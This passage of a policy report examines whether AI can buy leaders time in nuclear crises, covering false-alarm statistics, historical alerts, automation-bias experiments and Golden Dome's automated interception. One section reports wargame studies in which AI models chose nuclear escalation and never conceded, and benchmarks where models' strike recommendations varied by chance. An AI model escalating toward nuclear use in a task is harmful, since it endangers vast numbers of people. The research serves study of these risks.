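No state has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so a program meant to recognise such an attack has to learn from missile-test data, which developers can supplement with simulations. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, point out that the simulations depend on intelligence about enemy weapons, and the intelligence may be wrong. A program trained too narrowly on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one.

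Peacetime data may also be a poor guide to war. McDonnell and colleagues warn that if a headquarters lost contact with several sensors, a program could wrongly report a likely attack when the cause was a technical fault. During a conventional war, the enemy might also have jammed or destroyed the sensors without intending to use nuclear weapons. Chambers and colleagues expect cyber or physical attacks to have weakened American warning systems by the time a Russian nuclear strike was most likely. The software would then be working with unfamiliar and incomplete data.

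Hruby and Miller note that warning systems also rarely fail. Developers therefore have few real false alarms to learn from, and better models do not provide the missing data.

Falcone and colleagues observe that a system will correctly report "no attack" day after day, which may lead operators to trust it too much. This record is little evidence that the system would detect a real attack, because a program that couldn't detect one would have the same record.

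### Why most alarms could still be false

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough, for the same reason that most alarms were false in the search for launchers among ordinary trucks. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 suspicious events a year, such as space launches, falling debris and computer faults, and a real attack happens once in 100 years. One event in 100,000 is then an attack. Suppose also that the detector recognises 99.9 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm for only 0.1 percent of harmless events.

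Over 100 years, the detector will almost certainly catch the one attack, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is only about 1 percent. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general result:

P = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Here P is the chance that an alarm is real, p is the share of events that are attacks, s is the share of attacks that trigger the detector, and f is the share of harmless events that trigger it.

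| Case | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| One detector, as above | 1% |
| One detector with a tenth as many false alarms | 9% |
| Two independent detectors that must agree | 91% |
| Two detectors that must agree, but one false alarm in ten fools both | 9% |
| One detector in a crisis, when one event in 1,000 is an attack | 50% |
| The same crisis, with ten times the original false-alarm rate | 9% |

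Detecting every attack instead of 99.9 percent of them would barely change the first result. Reducing false alarms would help much more, and adding a second independent detector would help most. But if a tenth of the false alarms have a cause that affects both detectors, most of the second detector's benefit disappears.

In this example, the alarm raises the probability of a nuclear attack about a thousandfold, to 1 percent. That is a good reason to check other sensors and move the president to safety, but not to launch.

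As the crisis figures show, the same signal from the same detector is far more believable when war is close. But a crisis can also bring more cyberattacks, damaged sensors and unusual missile movements, which could all cause false alarms. Agahi notes that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat.

It would also be very hard to prove that a detector was good enough. For an alarm to be as likely real as false in peacetime, a single detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.001 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was below that level, engineers would need to test it on about 300,000 harmless events without one false alarm. At 1,000 events a year, that would take about 300 years. They could run simulated events much faster, but the results would depend on how realistic the simulations were.

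### The training tape of 1979

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape simulating such an attack into a NORAD computer, and the system sent the data across the nuclear command network. Missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

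The alarm reached the White House. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was about to call President Jimmy Carter when NORAD found that the warning was false. Radar sites had reported no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that after six minutes, satellite data had also failed to confirm an attack, and leaders decided against retaliation. Some officials had doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

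Herbert Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI system combining all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have treated the tape as a real attack. A realistic training tape contains the sensor data that officers would expect to see in a real attack, so someone had to look outside that data to discover the mistake.

There is a good argument that AI could have saved time here. The tape made a NORAD computer show an attack, but it did not make the satellites or radars detect one. A system connected directly to each sensor could have found the contradiction in seconds instead of minutes. With enough independent sensors, instead of an attack alarm, officers might have received a message that the warning computer was faulty.

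Which argument applies depends on where the AI gets its data. As Lin says, software that received data only from the contaminated computer could not have detected the error, but software that also received the original readings from satellites and radar sites probably would have detected it. Lin's "almost certainly" therefore seems too strong for a well-designed system. But the benefit comes mostly from the separate connections, because a simple rule that compared the reported attack with those readings would have caught the error without machine learning.

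Combining data can even make the problem worse. If many sensors feed one system and officers see only its conclusion, a single error can affect everything they see. Falcone and colleagues describe a fictional scenario set in 2028 in which an operator has less than two minutes to evaluate a warning and no access to the raw data behind it. An enemy could exploit the same weakness by feeding false signals into the system.

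*False Events*, a 1980 memorandum from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes a mistake similar to the one with the tape. During a simulation at a new radar site that was not yet in operation, the system mistook one simulated target for a real one, and a minute later NORAD convened a conference to assess it. False alerts on 3 and 6 June 1980 led the Senate Armed Services Committee to ask Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater to investigate.

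Ordinary engineering could prevent many such errors. In 1981 the congressional auditor, GAO, found that changes to message formats and error checking should prevent a repeat of the June alerts. In later testimony, GAO traced the false warnings to a faulty 46-cent chip and lax test procedures. Fixing the problems cost more than $16 million.

Officials disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. According to Time, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in 1980 that automated warning systems might mislead "from time to time", but that there was no chance that anyone would take an irretrievable step because of ambiguous computer information. GAO later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Brown's assurance depended on people having the time and willingness to doubt the computers.

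### Petrov's alarm of 1983

In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported an American missile attack. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. The system had probably misclassified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket plumes.

A direct connection to the sensors would not have helped here, because an AI system that relied on Oko alone would have received the same misleading data. The system might have recognised the reflection if its training had included similar cases, but developers would have had to anticipate those cases.

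More satellites viewing the launch sites from different angles could have helped a great deal. If they had detected no rockets, the alarm might never have reached Petrov. Radar would have been less useful in the first minutes because real missiles would still have been below its horizon, so detecting nothing would have been weak evidence that there was no attack.

Horowitz worries that a state that trusted AI completely might keep fewer watch officers or none, leaving nobody in Petrov's position. An officer who stayed might also be less willing to overrule the machine. One safeguard is to give officers a separate way to object. According to Hruby and Miller, Russia's warning system automatically alerts the leadership, but the duty officer can argue through another channel that the warning is an error.

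People can also trust a technology less than its performance justifies, which Horowitz describes as a "trust gap". A leader might then ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz suggests that a small trust gap could still help protect against automation bias in missile warning.

### Other ways to relieve the pressure

Chambers and colleagues identify four ways to reduce time pressure on a president:

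- Provide more time to gather information and deliberate.
- Make better use of the time available.
- Reduce the perceived need to decide so quickly.
- Give up the option of using nuclear weapons at such short notice.

The main purpose of AI in early warning is to give leaders more time. But Chambers and colleagues think the cheapest improvement would be to prepare the people involved. Few senior advisers have much practice making nuclear decisions, and an adviser who has to learn the procedure during an attack uses up time that better sensors can't recover. They recommend regular exercises, simpler briefings and a handbook that sets out in advance what information a president would need in different crises.

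The United States can reduce the need for a quick decision by making its forces and command links more likely to survive. It could prepare to send more submarines to sea and put bombers on alert faster in a crisis, or develop a mobile land-based missile. Better communications would also help, because a president who expects to lose contact with the forces has a reason to order a launch before that happens. AI could help forces and communications survive without giving the president more time before impact. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that it could reroute messages after an attack on satellites or help conceal weapons.

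Chambers and colleagues oppose giving up the option of prompt launch. Some advocates of that step would "de-alert" missiles by making physical changes so that crews need hours or days to prepare a launch. This would prevent a hasty launch on a false warning and might reassure other states that the United States was not planning a first strike. Chambers and colleagues object that crews would get less practice, that both sides would race to restore readiness in a crisis, and that an enemy might attack before the United States had finished. They also see little sign that Russia or China fears a surprise American attack, since both keep most of their mobile nuclear forces in garrison or port in peacetime.

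The objection about a race is persuasive against physical de-alerting, but it does not apply if a president leaves the missiles ready and decides not to launch on warning. Chambers and colleagues argue that enemies would find out about such a policy and that deterrence would suffer. How much it would suffer depends on what the United States would lose by waiting. Falcone and colleagues cite Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulations in which hundreds of silo missiles would probably survive a first strike, and Chambers and colleagues themselves describe submarines on patrol as survivable. An enemy would therefore have to expect heavy retaliation even if the United States launched no silo missiles before the attack arrived.

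### Deciding now and firing later

During an attack, a president could also order a response that begins a few hours later. Winnefeld, a retired admiral who commanded NORAD, calls this "decide under attack" in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019). The response would come from submarines, bombers that had taken off in time and any surviving silo missiles. The president could cancel the order if the warning proved false. If the attack was real and killed the president, the forces would still carry out the order.

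| President's choice | If the attack is real | If the warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | The United States retaliates | The United States starts a nuclear war by mistake |
| Give no order | The United States may fail to retaliate | The alarm ends as a close call |
| Order a delayed response | Surviving forces retaliate hours later | The president cancels the order |

A three-hour delay would give the president about 25 times as long to decide as Blair's seven minutes. It would also provide much better evidence, because within half an hour warheads would either explode or fail to arrive. No software improvement could provide equally strong evidence before impact.

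Winnefeld acknowledges one way the plan could cause a mistaken war. A false warning would have to lead the president to give the order, and then either the president would have to die with no successor available or the whole command system would have to fail. He considers this combination extremely unlikely.

That is probably right for accidents, but an enemy or terrorist group could cause the false warning and the loss of communications together. Falcone and colleagues, who support the proposal, recognise this weakness but reply that the delay would allow time to restore contact, and that other means of communication would remain because no warheads had landed. The risk is still much smaller than with an immediate launch, which nobody can cancel.

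Winnefeld would keep the option to launch immediately for a president who was certain of an attack. But Falcone and colleagues argue that merely having this option puts pressure on the president, who may fear the political and strategic consequences of not using it. A delayed option would relieve less of that pressure if advisers still presented it alongside an immediate launch that would save the silo missiles.

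Falcone and colleagues developed their version with machine learning in mind. If AI makes warnings harder for people to check, a delay gives officers time to examine them and lets the president correct a mistake. The delay also makes a cyberattack less useful to an enemy hoping to confuse the president long enough to prevent retaliation, because a delayed order would allow retaliation even if the confusion lasted until impact.

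### What AI adds once a state can wait

A state that can retaliate after an attack gains little from learning about it two minutes sooner. It still needs to know who attacked, what they hit and which of its own forces survived. Chambers and colleagues think faster assessment after a nuclear strike would give a president more time to consider the response, particularly in a regional war, where the attacker's intentions might be unclear. AI could help combine reports about the strike, but they would come from many sources and some would be slow to arrive.

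Waiting also makes AI safer to use. Herbert Lin's conditions for lowering the risk include enough time for people to review the output and a clear way to test whether it is correct. A state with hours to decide can meet the first condition more easily than one with minutes. Extra minutes are therefore most valuable to the states with the least time to check the AI's output.

Horowitz expects, for similar reasons, that states that doubt their ability to launch a second strike will take more risks with AI. A state confident in that ability can keep slower, more familiar procedures, so it has less reason to accept AI that is fast but unreliable. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might find automation especially tempting.

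The United States has one of the most secure second-strike forces in the world, and its commanders still want AI in NC3. But they mostly want it for planning, communications and maintenance, which are less dangerous uses than letting software decide whether an attack is real, so their interest is weaker evidence against this argument than it first seems. Russia is harder to reconcile with the argument, because it has a large nuclear force and has still developed an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in such weapons to its weakness in conventional forces, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Confidence in a second strike is therefore only one influence, and Horowitz says future evidence will have to show how much it matters.

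A state can reduce its dependence on warning by changing its forces. Lin points out that if the United States removed its silo missiles, it would no longer need to launch on warning, and a false alarm would be less dangerous whether or not AI had produced it. Chambers and colleagues would keep the missiles because the silos force an enemy to attack hundreds of separate targets. Without them, an enemy might hope to destroy the whole American force by hitting a few bases and finding every submarine on patrol, though nobody can find them all at present.

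## How well do people and AI models decide when they have only minutes?

The minutes that AI saves help only if a leader uses them to make a better choice. A direct test would give similar people the same missile warning, allow some of them four minutes and others ten, and compare their decisions. None of the main studies does this. Some set a time limit but do not measure its effect, and others vary the options without setting a time limit. One study compares crises with and without deadlines, but its players were AI models and it counted time in turns.

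### Seven minutes as president

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a peace researcher at the University of Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit. Each participant takes office as president, learns that missiles are on their way, and must decide whether to fire America's silo missiles before the attack destroys them. Weiner and Kütt collected their data from September to December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. The participants were Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington.

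People playing the president had seven or eight minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, about as long as Blair's timeline allows. Riles reports in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner, that two-thirds of them launched, even after warnings that the information was uncertain or the alarm might be false.

The share may have been higher at first. In ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, a reposted Guardian report, Kütt says that "only very few" of the participants up to then "decided not to respond". The two accounts may describe different groups, and neither gives the number of participants. Weiner and Kütt (2025) have since deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a data archive as *Nuclear Biscuit*, so other researchers can check.

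Princeton SGS concludes that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally during an attack. That may be right, but these accounts include no comparison with people who had longer to decide, so they don't show whether someone who launches after seven minutes would also launch after ten.

### How the list of options changes the choice

The simulation gave participants a list of three responses, and the list itself may have encouraged them to launch. Weiner tested this idea in a survey described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. More people declined to launch when the list included "don't launch" than when it contained only nuclear strikes. The people who switched would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. A president can always decline, but Weiner thinks a leader under stress may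 not consider declining unless someone mentions it. The article doesn't give the number of respondents or the size of the effect.

In a related study, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 2,957 American adults to imagine a costly ground war against Iran that the United States expected to win. One group chose between continuing the war and a nuclear strike expected to kill 2 million civilians, and 27.6 percent preferred the strike. When the researchers added the option of a different strike, expected to kill 100,000, support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40.0 percent.

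Asking the question twice does not explain the rise. In another group, which saw the smaller strike first, adding the larger one raised total support only from 31.6 to 32.2 percent.

The survey provides little evidence about launch on warning, because its scenario had no incoming missiles and Slovic and colleagues describe no time limit. But it suggests that a list of options can sway people who are in no hurry, so extra minutes might not protect a president from the effect. The planning software that General Cotton hoped for could therefore make nuclear use more likely by correctly adding a less destructive strike to the list. Adding "do not launch" to the list takes almost no time and doesn't require AI.

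### Relying on the first recommendation

A leader with little time may have fewer facts, fewer people to consult and less chance to question the first recommendation. Researchers have measured the third effect best.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident.

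Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. These percentages are out of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets had about an 8 percent chance of following it and the comparison group had about an 18 percent chance, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

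The result is encouraging, but training in the use of AI may not explain it. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the public had good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues still found the gap after adjusting for practice scores, but the cadets were also volunteers who did the task three years after the public. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) review accidents in driving, aviation and air defence, and warn that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors.

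The description of the adviser also influenced the cadets. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when told it had "undergone extensive testing", and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. The advice was right equally often in both cases, so the description alone nearly doubled its influence. In real life, it would be sensible to trust a tested adviser more. A president who hears that a warning system has passed every test might react the same way.

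A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. People could therefore find a very reliable warning system the hardest to doubt when it failed.

People under pressure can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

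In the aircraft experiment, cadets and the public both appeared to reject correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials analysed almost exactly matches the number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

The main results also don't separate the effect of having 7 seconds from that of having 10. They show how people treat advice when time is short, but not whether people would treat it better with more time.

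### Fewer facts and fewer advisers

Extra time gives a leader more facts only if new evidence arrives during it, such as the radar confirmation that comes between minutes 10 and 15 on Blair's timeline. Similarly, in some of the harder rounds of the aircraft experiment, the image hid one of the three features that participants needed, so looking longer would not have revealed it.

There is much less evidence on consultation. Each person in the surveys and the aircraft experiment decided alone, so the results cannot show what a few minutes with advisers would add. The Cuban Missile Crisis unfolded more slowly, and President Kennedy's advisers held 43 hours of recorded meetings, more than 300 times as long as Blair's seven minutes.

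Three more minutes would help most if they allowed a missing adviser to join the call, because the president might hear no new opinion if the same briefers just talked for longer. When a decision is not urgent, a rule about whom the president must consult could achieve more than faster software. NTI's *Risky Business* reports a proposal to require a president considering nuclear use to consult cabinet members, military advisers and the National Security Council, unless time is critical.

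AI could also reduce the number of people who could object. Kahn and colleagues describe an American army unit in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System, software for identifying targets, performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. That was conventional targeting, where speed matters more. A similar cut in a nuclear warning centre would leave far fewer officers to notice a mistake.

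### When more information makes the choice harder

A leader needs time to absorb information, so a longer briefing leaves less time to decide. Suppose a briefer needs 30 seconds for each item. Six items take three of Blair's seven minutes and leave four for the decision. If better software adds six more items, the briefing takes six minutes and leaves one. Options also become harder to compare as their number grows, because three options make three pairs and six make 15.

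In a briefing, Slovic (2023) argued that people have limited attention and simplify hard choices by focusing on the most prominent objective. Consistent with this, support for the smaller nuclear strike in his later survey rose from 13.8 percent when the scenario gave no number for American deaths to 50 percent when it predicted 40,000. A single number could have a similar effect on a president, whatever else the president's briefing contained.

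In Riles's account of the virtual-reality experiment, Weiner found that participants fell back on familiar language and institutional habits, and protected military assets instead of putting human survival first. They learned in the simulation that the attack would destroy their missiles, which may have made saving the missiles an obvious goal. More data about the incoming attack would not necessarily have made them question that goal.

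Slovic and Lin (2020) argue that fast, intuitive reactions may be the worst way to decide on nuclear use, which is a good reason to give leaders more time. *Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) presents a formal model in which stress, bias and sensitivity to losses increase errors of judgement, and more decision time reduces them. In such a model, software that saved a minute but added stress could leave a leader no better off. But these relationships are assumed, not measured, so the model cannot be used to estimate how much a minute is worth.

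Leaders could partly work through a complex crisis before it happens. Between October 2024 and February 2025, the European Leadership Network, a think tank, helped test a prototype "digital twin", a computer simulation of high-level nuclear decision-making. In *Technological complexity and risk reduction*, the network says that modelling how a crisis could escalate was one of the most valuable uses. AI may be more helpful in such rehearsals than in a seven-minute briefing, because participants can stop and check the software's output.

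### AI models facing a deadline

The clearest evidence on deadlines comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, ran 21 games in which AI models led rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On every turn, each side chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without knowing the other's choice. Twelve games had a stated deadline, such as 12 turns, and nine had none. The table leaves out games in which a model played against itself.

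| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. It was usually restrained without a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in about one game in six, but it used them in every game with a deadline. On Payne's scale, where all-out nuclear war scores 1,000, the median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900. Claude's median stayed at about 850, the level of a threat to launch a strategic nuclear attack, with or without a deadline.

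GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because the game, which sometimes simulated accidents, replaced its choice with a more extreme one. Gemini chose all-out war once. No model made a concession, even when it was losing.

Payne acknowledges that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. GPT-5.2 also faced a different mix of opponents, playing three of its four open-ended games against Claude, the strongest player, and five of its eight deadline games against Gemini, the weakest. The change in opponents does not fully explain GPT-5.2's improvement, because against Claude alone it lost all three open-ended games and won all three deadline games.

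A bigger problem is that the games set a deadline in turns and did not require the models to answer within a set number of minutes. The models knew that the game would end after a certain turn and that a side still behind would lose, which gave the losing side a reason to take a large risk before then. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline. In one of them, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the nineteenth, so many turns of thinking had postponed nuclear use without preventing it.

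Under launch on warning, a president has little time to think and also expects to lose the silo missiles when the warheads land. AI that speeds up the assessment gives the president more time to think, but it doesn't change when the warheads land. If leaders respond to deadlines as GPT-5.2 did, the extra minutes would help less than a force that can survive the attack, which removes the reason to fire before the deadline.

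The models also failed to use information they already had. Near the end of one deadline game, Claude noted that desperation might override GPT-5.2's apparent reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but still predicted only a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won the game.

Two more studies from 2026 tested a wider range of models, but neither varied the time available. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models make one decision in a fictional crisis and varied the language of the prompt. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

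*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions based on 76 crisis scenarios: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Each model answered every version of a question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the questions. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and a non-nuclear course in others.

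A leader who has time for only one recommendation could get advice that depends partly on chance. Software could run the same question through a model many times at once and report how much the answers differed, which would take little extra time. If the answers conflicted, the leader would have to decide which to trust, and Jensen and colleagues have neither correct answers nor human ones to guide that choice.

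Wording that raised the stakes had a smaller effect than Payne's deadlines. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Three models then chose nuclear options more often: DeepSeek by 8.3 percentage points, GPT-5.2 by 4.2 and GLM by 4.1. The other five models showed no significant change.

Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games in Payne's study, but in the benchmark every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers to the crisis questions. The rates are not directly comparable, because a game contains many turns and rewards winning. But GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and neither figure is a good guide to what it would advise in a different setting. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had also found that most models of the time escalated in wargames,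 and Lamparth and colleagues had found that models could be more aggressive than human experts.

### Would a head of state behave the same way?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let machines decide on nuclear launches. If so, the results for AI models matter mainly because a leader or an adviser might consult one. None of these studies tested a head of state with AI advice during a nuclear crisis, and the models' behaviour cannot show whether such a leader would follow the advice.

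The virtual-reality experiment comes closest to a president's task, and some of its participants worked on policy. But they knew that nobody would die. A real president would know that people could die, and might therefore be more cautious or find it harder to think.

Slovic's survey had many more participants, but they were members of the public. Daniel Post, who worked on the survey and once advised Strategic Command on nuclear strikes, argues that presidents are open to the same influences as everyone else. It is reasonable to expect an effect to run in the same direction for presidents, but its size may differ because a president has advisers, political experience and sole responsibility for the result.

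The average response of thousands of people is a weak guide to what one leader would do, with or without a few more minutes, because individuals differ so much. In the survey, respondents with the most punitive views on domestic policy were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as those with the least punitive views. That gap is much larger than the effect of adding an option to the list.

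The cadets' results probably apply better to warning officers than to presidents. Like the cadets, warning officers must classify objects quickly, with advice from a machine and some training in when to doubt it. A president has had much less practice and usually cannot check the evidence independently by the time of the briefing.

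## In which fights is the human decision the slowest step?

For most attacks with long-range missiles, the half-hour flight limits the attacker more than the minutes spent deciding. Decision time matters more for a defender trying to destroy an intercontinental missile while its engines are still burning, because they burn for only three to five minutes. In that time the defender has to detect the missile, work out where it is going, decide to fire and get an interceptor to it.

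### Hitting a missile while its engines burn

Defence in this "boost phase" is attractive because the missile has not yet released its warhead or any decoys. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates how many interceptors the United States would need in orbit to stop two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns out much sooner.

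| | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Earliest time to fire an interceptor | 65 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Latest useful interception | 285 seconds | 165 seconds |
| Engines stop | 289 seconds | about 170 seconds |
| Interceptors needed for ten missiles, with no time to decide | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Interceptors needed for ten missiles, with 30 seconds to decide | 5,500 | 36,000 |

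The group uses "decision time" more narrowly than D, to mean any pause after computers first estimate the missile's path. Officers could use the pause to check whether the launch is an intercontinental missile, some other missile or a deliberate imitation, and whether their own system is working properly.

Even a short pause means the defender needs many more interceptors, because each one can reach only missiles that are fairly close, and some must be within reach at every moment. An interceptor fired at once has 120 seconds to reach a Hwasong-18. After a 30-second pause it has 90, and it spends about 40 of those accelerating to its full speed of 4 km per second. The pause cuts its reach by about 30 percent, which halves the area it can cover, so the defender needs about twice as many interceptors. The group's fuller calculation gives 2.25 times as many. For ten Hwasong-18s, a 30-second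 pause for human judgement requires 20,000 extra interceptors, or about 670 for each second.

Even here, the interceptor's flight takes longer than the decision, but the defender can shorten the flight only by putting more interceptors in orbit beforehand. Once the attack begins, the defender can change only the decision time, and a slow decision can let through a missile that a fast one would have stopped. A defender with 16,000 interceptors who took 30 seconds to decide would have fewer than half the number needed for a decision that slow, and would probably miss several of the ten missiles.

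AI could give back only part of that half-minute. The system needs 15 to 20 seconds after detecting a launch to get a track good enough to fire on. The group thought that better sensors and machine learning might shorten this, but in 2025 nobody had quantified the improvement. If software cut the 15 seconds for a Hwasong-18 to five, an officer would gain ten seconds, which is enough to read an alert but hardly enough to question it. AI in early warning can give a president more time to think, but in boost-phase defence its main use would be to make the decision instead of a person.

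The estimates also favor the defender by assuming that every interceptor works, that North Korea uses no countermeasures, and that the United States does not try to protect Alaska or its northernmost cities. Scoles (2026) reports in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that the Congressional Budget Office has estimated that stopping ten intercontinental missiles would take about 7,800 interceptor satellites. That is between the group's figures for the two missiles when no time is allowed for a decision.

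### Why a late shot can't be recovered

A president who is slow to launch on warning may lose the silo missiles but can still retaliate with submarines, while a defender who fires too late in the boost phase has no similar reserve. Once the engines stop, the warhead is moving fast enough to coast to its target, even if an interceptor then destroys the empty rocket behind it. More interceptors move into range as they circle the Earth, but this takes about 200 seconds, and a Hwasong-18 burns out before then.

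Interceptors on ships or drones have the same difficulty. North Korean missiles bound for the United States fly north over China, so an interceptor fired from the Sea of Japan has to chase them while they are still gaining speed. Intercepting later gives the interceptor more time to fly, but the missile moves further inland during that time. Against a Hwasong-18, a 30-second pause before firing would cut the interceptor's reach by about 135 km. The American Physical Society group found that this would leave no safe place to fire from.

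A defender has to hit a Hwasong-15 aimed at Los Angeles within 260 seconds to protect both the city and Alaska's Aleutian Islands. A hit between 260 and 285 seconds would still save Los Angeles, but the warhead could land in the islands.

After the boost phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which gives the defender another chance to intercept it and gives people time to decide. But the warhead may be travelling among decoys and pieces of the rocket, and the group considers the problem of telling them apart unsolved. Deciding faster does little to help the defender identify the warhead.

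Firing hastily is also risky. Interceptors that missed a North Korean missile would come down in China or Russia. If the system fired at something harmless, the United States would have sent several interceptors, perhaps dozens, over Chinese territory and might have to explain this during a crisis.

### How automated is Golden Dome?

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a new American missile defence, soon known as Golden Dome. The order called for large numbers of interceptors in space that could hit missiles in the boost phase (Stein, Lewis and Lair, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, 2026). None is operational yet. In August 2026, twelve contractors passed ground tests that included moving data from sensors to interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027 (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026).

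The command software is also at an early stage. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests, including one in New Mexico in June, were meant to validate the software and the links between sensors and weapons. Officials plan bigger tests over the following year if Congress funds them.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and would become more automated as the threat accelerated. Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon research official, had already gone further, arguing that the command system must make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). A speaker quoted by Defense One in 2025 wanted software to recommend interceptions and people to supervise,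 so that a crew of a dozen could shrink to two.

Guetlein's sliding scale does not specify who would move it. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, ask who would decide that the threat had accelerated, which shots the system would then take by itself, and what would happen if an enemy learned how to trigger the change. They support Golden Dome but complain that the government, which has bought sensors and is buying interceptors, has bought nothing to decide which interceptor should fire at which missile.

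One proposal is to write the rules for firing in advance and rehearse them. Its proponents point to Israel, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds without human approval. This seems a weak precedent for automatic firing, because a volley fired from orbit by mistake could land in China, which is far worse than sending people to shelters unnecessarily. Israel has also tested its rules against thousands of real launches, and no defender has comparable experience with intercontinental missiles.

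An enemy can also exploit automatic firing. The American Physical Society group lists decoy rockets among the countermeasures that North Korea could probably manage. Officers with a minute to spare might recognise some of the decoys, but a system that has to fire within seconds would probably waste interceptors on them. Stein and colleagues expect Russia and China to find countermeasures easily, and they consider interceptors in space a poor choice for the United States.

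Golden Dome's interceptors would not carry nuclear weapons, so the American pledges about human control of nuclear use do not cover them. But a fully automatic Golden Dome would be hard to reconcile with the understanding Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, unless the two governments decide that firing at a missile over Chinese territory is not a major military action.

### Short flights and attacks on leaders

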